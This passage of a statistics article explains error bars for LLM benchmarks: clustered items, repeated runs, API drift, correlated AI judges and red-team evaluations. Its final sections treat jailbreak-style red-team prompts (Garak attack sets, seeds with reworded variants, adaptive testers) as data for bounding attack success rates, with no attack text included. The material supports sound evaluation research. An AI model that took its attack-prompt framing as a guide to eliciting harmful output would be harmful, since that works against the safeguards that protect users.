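MacKinnon and colleagues follow the older, model-based approach, which treats each group's effect as a random draw that would be redrawn in another sample, even if the researcher picked the individuals one by one. Under that approach, correlation within a group is a reason to cluster. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the algebra and history questions because the design-based interval is for the model's average over this bank, while the model-based interval is for a wider process that could have produced a bank on other subjects. With only two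 subjects, the model-based interval would estimate that wider uncertainty very poorly.

### Subject and level in MATH-500

Qiu used MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition mathematics problems, to show that a good fit to the design effect formula is not evidence of clustered sampling. The benchmark doesn't record sources, so Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. In one experiment, each draw took every problem from 12 groups, so the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw. The pilot estimate was ρ = 0.40. The formula predicted a 3.14-fold rise in the standard deviation, and the measured rise was 2.87-fold. Widening the usual intervals raised their coverage from 0.58 to 0.95.

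In the second experiment, Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw. The usual interval then had 0.99 coverage without correction, because differences in difficulty between the groups no longer made the score vary between draws. A developer who widened the error bar on a fixed-mix benchmark because of the first result would make it about three times as wide as necessary.

Qiu concludes that the formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variation, whether or not the groups are shared sources. Qiu recommends fixing the subject and difficulty mix first, then calculating ρ for labels that would still change in a repetition. On SWE-bench, the median ρ for repositories fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu allowed for task difficulty, so much of the difference between repositories came from how hard their tasks were.

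### Groups inferred from the text

Under the design-based view, a developer should look up how the items were sampled, but many benchmarks have no record of this. In adversarial benchmarks, authors often write many prompts around one known weakness without noting which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, argue for recovering the groups from the wording. They convert each prompt into an embedding and cluster the prompts with the most similar embeddings. They infer the number of clusters from the data, favouring numbers that fit the model's successes and failures. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and every cluster has equal weight in the final score.

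One test of inferred prompt groups used four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, with 25 runs of two small models. Grouping the prompts reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%, and the results were usually close to those from human-labelled groups. On the AnsiRaw set, the plain averages put the attack success rate at 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B. Inferred groups narrowed the gap, with rates of 26% and 24%, and human labels reversed it, with rates of 20% and 23%.

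These shifts come from giving equal weight to each cluster instead of each prompt. If 60 of 100 prompts are rewordings of a single attack, the plain average mainly measures that attack, and the weighted score is more useful to a reader interested in the range of attacks. But the two averages estimate different quantities, so reweighting does more than correct the error bar.

Llewellyn and colleagues also report that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They calculate this factor by counting each cluster as one sample, which is correct only if all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, as their model assumes. In the 100-passage example, this method would give 100 independent samples, but the effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 is 357.

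Their intervals don't include the widening implied by the design effect. For AnsiRaw and Mamba-2.8B, the plain interval runs from 22% to 40% and theirs from 24% to 28%. With their main embedding model, all eight intervals are narrower than the plain ones, because the calculation averages the success rates of the clusters already in the benchmark and doesn't allow for drawing other clusters. The intervals therefore describe how reliably 25 runs measure these attacks, and give little information about how the model would do against new ones.

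Similar wording is also weak evidence about how questions were sampled. Llewellyn and colleagues found that prompts were more clumped than randomly scattered points in all 15 benchmarks or subsets they examined, but questions drawn independently from a bank of algebra and history questions would be clumped too, because the bank itself is. As Abadie and colleagues argue, neither clumping nor correlated scores can show which groups would be redrawn if the sampling were repeated. Text can still preserve traces of how a benchmark was made, as Llewellyn and colleagues point out. If 40 prompts differ only in a name or a number, somebody almost certainly produced them from one template, even if no record of it survives.

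A developer without records can therefore treat inferred groups as candidates, read the prompts in each, and keep the groups whose prompts seem to share an origin. Topics that any new version of the benchmark would also cover should be treated as fixed. The developer can then compute a clustered standard error from the remaining groups and compare it with the usual one. If the two are 2.05 and 2.42 points, few conclusions will depend on which is used. If they differ by a factor of three, as they do for DROP, the developer has to say whether the score is meant to apply to new sources.

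## Are repeated samples from one model exchangeable?

Running a model several times on each item produces clustered answers even when the items are independent, because all the answers to one item share its difficulty. Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on each of 100 items, with a new random seed every time. The model always solves half the items and solves the other half 40% of the time, so its expected score is 70%.

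For any one item, the ten scores are i.i.d. If the model solves item 7 with probability 0.4, each answer is a separate draw with that probability, and knowing the first score doesn't help to predict the second. The 1,000 pooled scores, however, are not exchangeable. If we know only that the first answer to some item was wrong, the item must be one of the harder half, so the chance that its second answer is right is 40% instead of 70%. Scores are therefore correlated within an item but not between items, and shuffling all 1,000 would separate the correlated scores.

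### The two-level variance formula

Write n for the number of items and k for the number of answers to each. The score on answer j to item i is pᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where pᵢ is the model's chance of solving the item and eᵢⱼ is the random error in that answer. The benchmark score is then

s̄ = (1/n) Σ pᵢ + (1/nk) ΣΣ eᵢⱼ.

The first part changes only if the developer draws new items. Its variance is σ_b²/n, where σ_b² is the variance of the pᵢ between items. The second part averages nk independent errors, so its variance is σ_w²/(nk), where σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The errors average zero on every item, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

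Var(s̄) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

In the example, every pᵢ is 0.3 above or below the average of 0.7, so σ_b² = 0.09. Only the harder half has any randomness, so σ_w² = ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

| Calculation | Standard error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| √(0.21/1,000), pooling all the answers | 1.45 points | How much would the score vary if the model answered 1,000 new items once each? |
| √(0.09/100 + 0.12/1,000) | 3.2 points | How much would it vary with 100 new items and ten answers to each? |
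| √(0.12/1,000) | 1.1 points | How much would it vary with ten new answers to each of the same 100 items? |

For the evaluation the developer ran, the pooled figure is wrong for both kinds of claim, as it was for Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode runs. It would be correct for an evaluation with 1,000 different items.

The developer doesn't need to know the two variances in advance. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each item's answers and calculating the standard error from those averages, which gives about 3.2 points here. To get the standard error for the same items, the developer can estimate σ_w² from how much the scores vary across the ten answers to each item.

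Collecting more answers per item soon does little to reduce the standard error for claims about new items. That error is 4.6 points with one answer per item and 3.2 with ten, and it can't fall below 3.0 however many the developer collects.

Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. If the harder items were true-or-false questions with one-word answers, the model would get all of them wrong, because the right answer has a probability of only 0.4. The score would fall from 70% to 50%, and the standard error for new items would rise to 5.0 points.

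### What can change during a run

Separate seeds make the answers to one item i.i.d. only if the same system produces all of them under the same conditions. Many developers use a model through an API, and the provider can change the system behind it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, new system prompts and quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision) among the possible changes.

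To see how often model endpoints change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They recorded the log-probabilities of each reply's first token and compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

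At that rate, a week-long evaluation has a little under a 2% chance of including a change, and a month-long one has about a 7% chance. The true rate is uncertain because Chauvin and colleagues flagged only large jumps, and some of those may reflect new hardware or software instead of a new model. Two providers declined to give details of suspected changes, and two did not reply.

Faults can also affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error that began on August 5, 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports that 16% of requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. If every request has the same small chance of being misrouted, the answers to an item are still i.i.d., with a slightly different success rate, but they stop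 being i.i.d. when that chance rises during the run. The routing was also sticky, so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, which makes answers sent close together dependent.

A product can change while using the same model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Anthropic's coding agent in March and April 2026 that did not affect the API or the model weights. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic says that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and that its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Anyone who ran a benchmark through Claude Code over those weeks was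 sampling from several different systems.

### Server load and rounding

Server load can alter an answer even if the provider changes nothing. Computers round their intermediate results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly the same probability, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

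Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

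Hardware and batch size can affect scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. At the usual 16-bit precision, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 1.04 points on MATH-500. At 32-bit precision, the standard deviations were zero and 0.12 points.

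Most of the contrast between the two benchmarks comes from their size, since AIME has 30 problems and MATH-500 has 500. Even so, AIME's standard deviation of 9.15 points is surprisingly large. If rounding changed each answer independently, it could be at most √(0.25/30), or 9.13 points, and only if the model had a 50% chance of solving every problem. Some combinations may have lowered accuracy on many problems at once, which would make the hardware a shared factor, but 12 combinations are too few to be sure.

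Rounding can break exchangeability only if the load on the server follows a pattern in time, for example by peaking every afternoon. If the load is unrelated to when the developer sends each request, rounding only adds to σ_w², like any other randomness in the answers.

Large differences between runs are therefore not evidence of drift. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. On 500 tasks, the two-level formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points when σ_w² is 0.11, slightly less than in the example above, so ordinary randomness in the answers could explain the variation.

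### Caches, memory and time limits

Some evaluation setups save a model's response and return it whenever the same prompt comes in. If this happens in the 100-item example, the developer gets ten copies of one answer to each item. The ten scores for each item agree, so the estimated standard error for a rerun is zero, although the true figure is √(0.12/100), or 3.5 points. A permutation test can't detect the copying, because ten identical scores are the same in any order. The developer can detect it by checking whether the responses match word for word.

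Agents can carry information from one attempt to the next. An agent that keeps notes might fail a task three times, find the solution and then succeed seven times, giving the scores 0001111111. A shared environment can have the same effect on an agent without memory if the first attempt installs a missing program that later attempts use. Giving each attempt an empty memory and a fresh copy of the environment prevents both problems.

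A fresh copy of a task may still differ from last month's copy. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, many of which rely on outside software. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. In some of them, outside software had changed since the benchmark's release, and others allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions.

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, replacing strict resource limits with none raised the same model's score on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by six points and cut the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when it is busy, but has not measured this formally. Slow responses matter most when time limits are tight. Terminal-Bench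 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never use up, and its rules require new runs whenever a task or its resources change.

### Shuffling time within each item

A developer can check for drift with a restricted permutation test, which shuffles time stamps only among answers to the same item. Differences in difficulty between items then can't cause a rejection.

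The developer has to plan for this test by collecting the answers in rounds, each with one answer to every item. If all ten answers to item 1 were collected first, followed by all ten to item 2, a gradual decline would look as if the later items were harder, and shuffling within items would barely detect it.

Suppose the developer suspects in advance that a service will get worse during the day and runs six items in four rounds:

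| Item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets nine of 12 right in the first two rounds and three of 12 in the last two. The statistic is the number right in the first two rounds. Items A and F contribute the same amount in every shuffle. Item B has two right answers in four places, and a shuffle puts both in the first two rounds one time in six. The same is true of D. Item C has its only wrong answer in the last two rounds half the time, and E has its only right answer in the first two rounds half the time. No shuffle can exceed nine, and the chance of equalling it is

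p = 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/144 = 0.007.

This test can detect a factor that affects all the items in a round, such as a busy hour on the server. Four rounds at different times give four draws of that factor, instead of the single draw in a run made all at once.

If rounds do differ, the variance formula needs another term. Write σ_r² for the variance in the model's accuracy between rounds. With k rounds under separately drawn conditions,

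Var(s̄) = σ_b²/n + σ_r²/k + σ_w²/(nk).

In the 100-item example, a σ_r of two points would raise the standard error for the same items from 1.1 to 1.3 points. If the developer ran all ten rounds in the same hour, the rounds would share one draw of the conditions. The middle term would then be σ_r² instead of σ_r²/10, and the standard error would be 2.3 points. This supports Anthropic's advice to run public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days.

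Right-or-wrong scores are not very sensitive to brief faults. Suppose that in the worst hour of August 2025, the 16% of requests that were misrouted each had a 20-point lower chance of success. A round of 100 items in that hour would score 3.2 points lower on average, but the random error in one round's score is about 3.5 points, so the test would usually miss the fault. The log-probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues used carry more information. In their experiments, a permutation test on ten one-token replies from each version of a model could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for a test with 100 algebra questions. But log-probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

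### Rerunning the items in a new order

If the developer has only one answer per item, they can't shuffle answers within an item. In the twelve scores from earlier, 111110010000, the model got five of the first six items right and one of the last six. Either the file starts with easier items, or something got worse during the run.

The developer can find out by running the items again in a new random order, such as 7, 3, 12, 1, 10, 5, 8, 2, 11, 4, 9, 6. This order puts three of the original first six items in each half of the new run. If each cause repeated itself perfectly, the second run would look like this:

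| Cause of the pattern | Scores in the new order | Right among items 1–6 and 7–12 | Right in the first and last six positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | 010101110100 | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| The run | 111110010000 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 1 |

If the pattern follows the items into the new random order, it comes from the file. If it stays in the same positions, it comes from the run, and the developer can also calculate a p-value. If position made no difference, at least five of the six right answers would fall in the first half in 37 of 924 possible arrangements, so p = 0.040. This p-value is valid even if the original file was sorted by difficulty, because the developer drew the new order at random.

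A pattern of the second kind could have several causes. For example, the server might have slowed down, or the agent might have filled up a shared disk. Restarting the environment halfway through another run would help distinguish these, because it would empty the disk but not speed up the server.

Neither test can detect a fault that lasts for the whole run, such as a switch to a weaker model before the first answer.

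### Testing while the answers arrive

A developer might want to stop an expensive run as soon as something goes wrong. Checking a p-value after every round and stopping when it falls below 0.05 causes too many false alarms, because each check adds another chance of one. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for binary data that remains valid when checked after every round.

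Many such tests work like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before seeing each score, bets on whether the answer is right or wrong. The stake never falls below zero, and the odds are set so that it doesn't grow on average if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call such a stake a nonnegative supermartingale. If the hypothesis is true, the stake's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, so the tester can check it after every score and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if it reaches 20.

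For exchangeability, this approach has no power at all. Suppose the next bet multiplies the stake by a if the score is right and by b if it is wrong. The exchangeable sequences include i.i.d. sequences with every possible accuracy p, so the bet has to satisfy

pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1

for every p between 0 and 1. With p close to 1, this requires a ≤ 1. With p close to 0, it requires b ≤ 1. The stake can therefore never rise, whatever scores arrive.

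Ramdas and colleagues reach the same result by a more general route. If a stake doesn't grow on average under either of two accuracies, it also doesn't grow on average for a model that switches from one to the other partway through. By switching after every score, we can imitate any sequence of right and wrong answers, including those far from exchangeable.

An e-process avoids this problem because it doesn't have to satisfy a condition at every step. It is a nonnegative running number whose expected value, for every exchangeable source, is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. As before, rejecting exchangeability when the number reaches 20 gives a test at the 5% level. To construct an e-process, the tester only needs to find, for each accuracy p, a fair series of bets whose stake is always at least as large as the e-process, and the bets can differ for each p.

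Ramdas and colleagues' e-process looks for Markov dependence, in which the chance of a right answer depends on whether the previous answer was right. It is

R = average likelihood under Markov models / highest likelihood under any i.i.d. model.

The likelihood is the probability of the exact sequence of scores so far under a given model. The denominator of R is the likelihood under the observed accuracy, which is the highest likelihood possible under any i.i.d. model. The denominator is therefore at least as large as the likelihood under the true accuracy, so R never exceeds the stake from a fair series of bets against that accuracy. This makes R valid for i.i.d. scores and, by de Finetti's theorem, for every infinite exchangeable sequence.

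The numerator averages over all possible values of two chances, that of a right answer after a right one and that of a right answer after a wrong one. With the weights Ramdas and colleagues chose, it has an exact formula. Each of the two previous results contributes the factor

Γ(r + ½) × Γ(w + ½) / (π × (r + w)!),

where r and w count the right and wrong answers that came straight after it, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The numerator is half the product of the two factors, the half being the probability of the first score.

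Suppose an agent attempts one task 41 times and succeeds 21 times. It succeeds on 16 of the 20 attempts that follow a success, but on only four of the 20 that follow a failure. The numerator of R is 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and the denominator is 4.6 × 10⁻¹³, so R is about 68. This is well above 20, so the developer would reject exchangeability.

Being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. An R of 68 corresponds to a p-value of 1/68, or 0.015. If the developer had planned to test only once, after 41 attempts, the permutation test based on the number of runs would have given p = 0.00004 for the same scores.

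Ramdas and colleagues prove that R grows exponentially if, in the long run, the success rate after a right answer differs from the rate after a wrong one. When the scores are exchangeable, R shrinks towards zero. In the repeating pattern 00110011, each result is followed equally often by a right and a wrong answer, so R also shrinks, even though the pattern is not exchangeable. A version of R that uses the last two results would detect this pattern.

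The test is also slow to detect a single silent update. In the earlier example where accuracy falls from 80% to 60% halfway through, R would typically need more than 10,000 scores to reach 20. The largest cumulative deviation needs only 500 scores to detect the drop, but it works only as a single test run at the end.

The test must use scores from repeated attempts at one item. In the 100-item example, if a developer sent all ten requests for one item before moving to the next, neighbouring scores would be similar, so R would grow even if the system never changed. The developer could instead choose one item that the model solves about half the time, resend it throughout the run and apply the test only to that item's scores.

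### Several AI judges as repeated raters

When no simple rule can score a response, evaluators often use another language model to judge it, and some take the majority vote of a panel of judges. The votes on one response resemble repeated samples, but judges that make the same mistakes add much less information than independent judges would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each judge said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

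The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With judges in place of the items in a cluster, the effective sample size is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Averaging nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.391 reduces error variance by about 54%, compared with 89% for independent judges. Any number of judges with this correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

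All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94% for the majority vote. The effective number of judges was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar data sets, and 1.99 on a task where judges chose the better of two responses. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94.

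Some pairs are harder than others for every judge. To allow for this, Kohli used a restricted permutation, splitting the pairs into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed and shuffling each judge's errors separately within each group. The average correlation in the shuffled data was 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.391.

This rules out chance, but human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for a language model. Difficulty still varies a lot within each of the three groups, and the separate shuffles remove that variation too. Also, when people are almost evenly split, several judges may choose a reasonable answer that isn't the most common one. Near-even splits can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

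Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families for shared failures. For each pair of models, they measured a question's difficulty by the failure rate of the other 16. They then checked whether the pair failed together more often than two independent models would at that difficulty, and found significant dependence. Judges that shared more failures with the model they were judging also tended to approve more of its wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.51 on MMLU-Pro and 0.44 on MATH-500.

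The two studies disagree about whether better voting rules help. In Kohli's tests, the rules that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Kuai and colleagues gained 3.5 points over majority voting by giving less weight to judges that shared failures with one another or with the model under test. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different and Kohli's rules didn't account for failures shared with the model under test.

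Item scores also share a factor when the same panel grades every item. If all nine judges tend to accept confident but wrong answers, they will raise the score on the whole benchmark, and the evaluator can't detect this bias by adding items or votes. The evaluator can estimate it by having people grade a random sample of the responses and comparing their grades with the panel's.

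## What changes when the items are red-team prompts and successes are rare?

In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. Each prompt is an item, and a harmful response counts as a success. A well-defended model may produce no successes. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the developer needs an upper bound on the success rate instead.

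Red-team prompts are seldom independent draws from one population. Testers often write a few seed prompts and then many reworded variants of each. A model that refuses the seed will probably refuse most of its variants too, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of prompts. Many testers also choose each prompt after seeing how the model answered the earlier ones, which changes what the results can estimate.

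### Three hundred prompts and no harmful response

Suppose a developer sends 300 prompts and gets no harmful response. If the prompts are i.i.d. and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

When none of n prompts succeeds, a quick approximation to the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

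Now suppose the 300 prompts are 30 seeds with 10 variants each. If the variants of each seed always succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively tested 30 prompts, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%. If the correlation between variants of a seed is ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%.

The 5.5% is only a rough guide. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but this bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that all ten variants of a seed fail is

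(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10).

For 30 seeds, the chance of no successes is the 30th power of this product. It equals 5% when p is 3.4%, well below 5.5%. Other ways of spreading the success rates across seeds give different bounds, even with the same ρ:

| How success rates differ between seeds, with ρ = 0.5 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| A few seeds always succeed and the rest share one low rate | 1.8% |
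| The rates follow a beta distribution | 3.4% |
| Most seeds never succeed and the rest succeed about half the time | 5.0% |

Suppose that ρ = 0.5, most seeds never succeed, and about half the variants of each remaining "weak" seed succeed. Ten variants of a weak seed will then almost certainly include a success, so a run with no successes shows that at most 9.5% of seeds are weak. Since only about half of a weak seed's variants succeed, the overall success rate is at most about 5%. No other distribution of seed success rates with ρ = 0.5 gives a higher bound, so 5.5% is slightly cautious here.

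But the developer can't estimate ρ from 300 identical scores. Official health surveys have the same problem when nobody in a sample has a condition. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the estimated variance is then zero and the effective sample size undefined. Their standard uses the plain sample size instead and flags the figure for statistical review. Doing the same for the red-team run would mean ignoring the seeds. The developer could instead use a ρ estimated from an older model that fails on some of the same prompts, as Qiu did with coding tasks, but would have to assume that the new model's failures cluster to the same degree.

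Stopping when the error bar looks narrow enough is also risky. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) examines a rule that starts with 30 trials and continues until the usual interval is narrow enough. If the true rate is 1%, the first 30 trials have a 74% chance of including no successes. The interval then has zero width, so the rule stops at once with an estimate of zero. At a rate of 0.1%, this happens 97% of the time.

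### Permutation tests with almost no successes

A permutation test can't show whether the seeds matter when all 300 scores are zero. Every shuffle gives the same sequence, so every shuffled statistic equals the original and

p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1.

The test has no power in a run with no harmful responses, whatever statistic or shuffle it uses, including those based on seed labels or neighbours in an embedding space. Safety claims most often rest on this kind of result.

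Clustering also makes a run with no successes more likely. At a true success rate of 1%, 300 independent prompts produce no successes in about 5% of runs. If most seeds never succeed and the rest succeed about half the time, as in the last row of the table, 30 seeds produce none in about 55% of runs. In the other 45%, at least one seed is weak and about five of its variants succeed. A test that shuffles the scores across the seeds will then almost always reject exchangeability, but by then the developer already has several harmful responses from one seed.

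With a handful of successes, only a few p-values are possible. The table applies the same test to 30 seeds of 10 variants.

| Successes | Where they fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any seed | 1 |
| 2 | Different seeds | 1 |
| 2 | The same seed | 0.030 |
| 3 | Three different seeds | 1 |
| 3 | Two in one seed, one in another | 0.089 |
| 3 | All in the same seed | 0.0008 |

A single success can't show clustering, because it belongs to one seed however the scores are shuffled. Two successes from the same seed are enough to reject exchangeability at the 5% level, but a third from a different seed raises the p-value above 0.05.

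Tests based on file order are just as coarse. One success has 300 possible positions, so no p-value can be below 1/300. The number of runs is two if the success comes first or last and three otherwise, which gives a p-value of 0.007 or 1. The runs test therefore rejects only when the success is at one end of the file, which has nothing to do with clustering.

### Inferring the groups from the wording

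A developer who doesn't know which prompts share a seed could use the method of Llewellyn and colleagues, described earlier. It groups prompts by their wording, gives each group a single success rate and averages those rates with equal weight. The method is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which starts with assumptions and updates them using the results. It starts by assuming that the number of groups follows a distribution centred on about half the number of prompts, and that each group's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It draws 10,000 possible numbers of groups and gives more weight to those that fit the results better.

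Llewellyn and colleagues compared the method with three that ignore clusters: one rate for all prompts, a separate rate for each prompt, and the plain average with its usual interval. They also compared it with a fourth that used clusters labelled by people. In each round they held out a fifth of the prompts and predicted their success rates from the rest. The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for Mamba-2.8B on the four sets of Garak attacks.

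| Benchmark | Prompts | One rate for all prompts | Inferred clusters | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnsiRaw | 58 | 45.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Repeat | 36 | 22.0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| EnFr | 64 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| JavaScript | 64 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The reduction in error ranges from 4% on EnFr to 73% on AnsiRaw. For the second model, Pythia-2.8B, it ranges from 20% to 41%. The other two methods without clusters did about as badly as using one rate for all prompts.

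Llewellyn and colleagues found that pairs of prompts their method often clustered together tended to be pairs that people also judged to be related. Changing the prior assumptions made little difference unless the new ones were very restrictive. Replacing the embeddings with a simpler comparison of the words in each prompt also gave broadly similar results, although on Repeat the error for Mamba rose from 13.8 to 20.7, almost as high as with no clusters. On AnsiRaw, the inferred clusters did slightly better than the human labels. The researchers suggest that fixed groups may be too rigid when it is unclear which prompts are independent.

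These results mainly show that the method can predict how a model will respond to new variants of familiar attacks. When Llewellyn and colleagues held out prompts, they used the human labels to keep the mix of clusters similar in the held-out and remaining data, so most held-out prompts shared a cluster with some of the remaining ones. The comparison doesn't test whether the method can predict the success of an entirely new seed, which is harder.

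### What the method assumes when nothing succeeds

Llewellyn and colleagues chose these four benchmarks partly because the attacks sometimes succeed. A run with no successes can't show whether the method's assumptions are wrong, such as the assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. A run with successes could reveal that some prompts in a cluster often work and others never do, but a run of 300 failures is compatible with any grouping of the prompts.

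Even when no prompt succeeds, the results affect the weight given to each number of clusters, because a cluster with N responses and no successes contributes a factor of 1/(N + 1). With one response per prompt, a single cluster of 300 prompts contributes 1/301, while 30 clusters of ten contribute a combined (1/11)³⁰. This favours a few large clusters, although the run contains no information about which prompts fail together.

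The starting assumption about each cluster's success rate matters even more. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, so its mean is 50%. After N failures and no successes in a cluster, it gives an estimated rate of 1/(N + 2). The table shows these estimates for 300 prompts that never succeeded, with the number of clusters fixed.

| Clusters | One response per prompt | 25 responses per prompt |
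|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster of 300 prompts | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 30 clusters of 10 | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| 300 clusters of 1 | 33% | 3.7% |

With 30 clusters and one response per prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 11%. It would exclude a true rate of 1%, even though the developer has seen no harmful responses. Each cluster has too few responses to outweigh the prior, and averaging 30 such clusters makes the overall estimate look precise.

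The published results include a milder case on the JavaScript benchmark, where the plain average for Mamba was 4%. Giving every prompt its own rate and a uniform prior raised the estimate to 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%, even with 25 responses per prompt.

Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another common default, would reduce the 8.3% in the table to 4.5%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has not yet occurred, and recommend building the available information into the prior. For a red-team evaluation, that information could include how often the same seeds worked on earlier models.

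### Prompts chosen after earlier results

So far the developer has chosen all the prompts in advance. An adaptive tester might instead try one seed after another until something works, then send variants of the successful seed. Successes will then be concentrated near the end of the record, even if the model never changes. A test may reject exchangeability because of the tester's choices, and that result does not show how successes would cluster in a fixed set of prompts.

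Nair and Janson (2023) show in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* that an exact test is still possible if the analyst knows the rule that chose each prompt. The test weights each reshuffled data set according to how likely the rule was to produce it. An automated tester could record these probabilities, but a person following hunches usually can't supply them.

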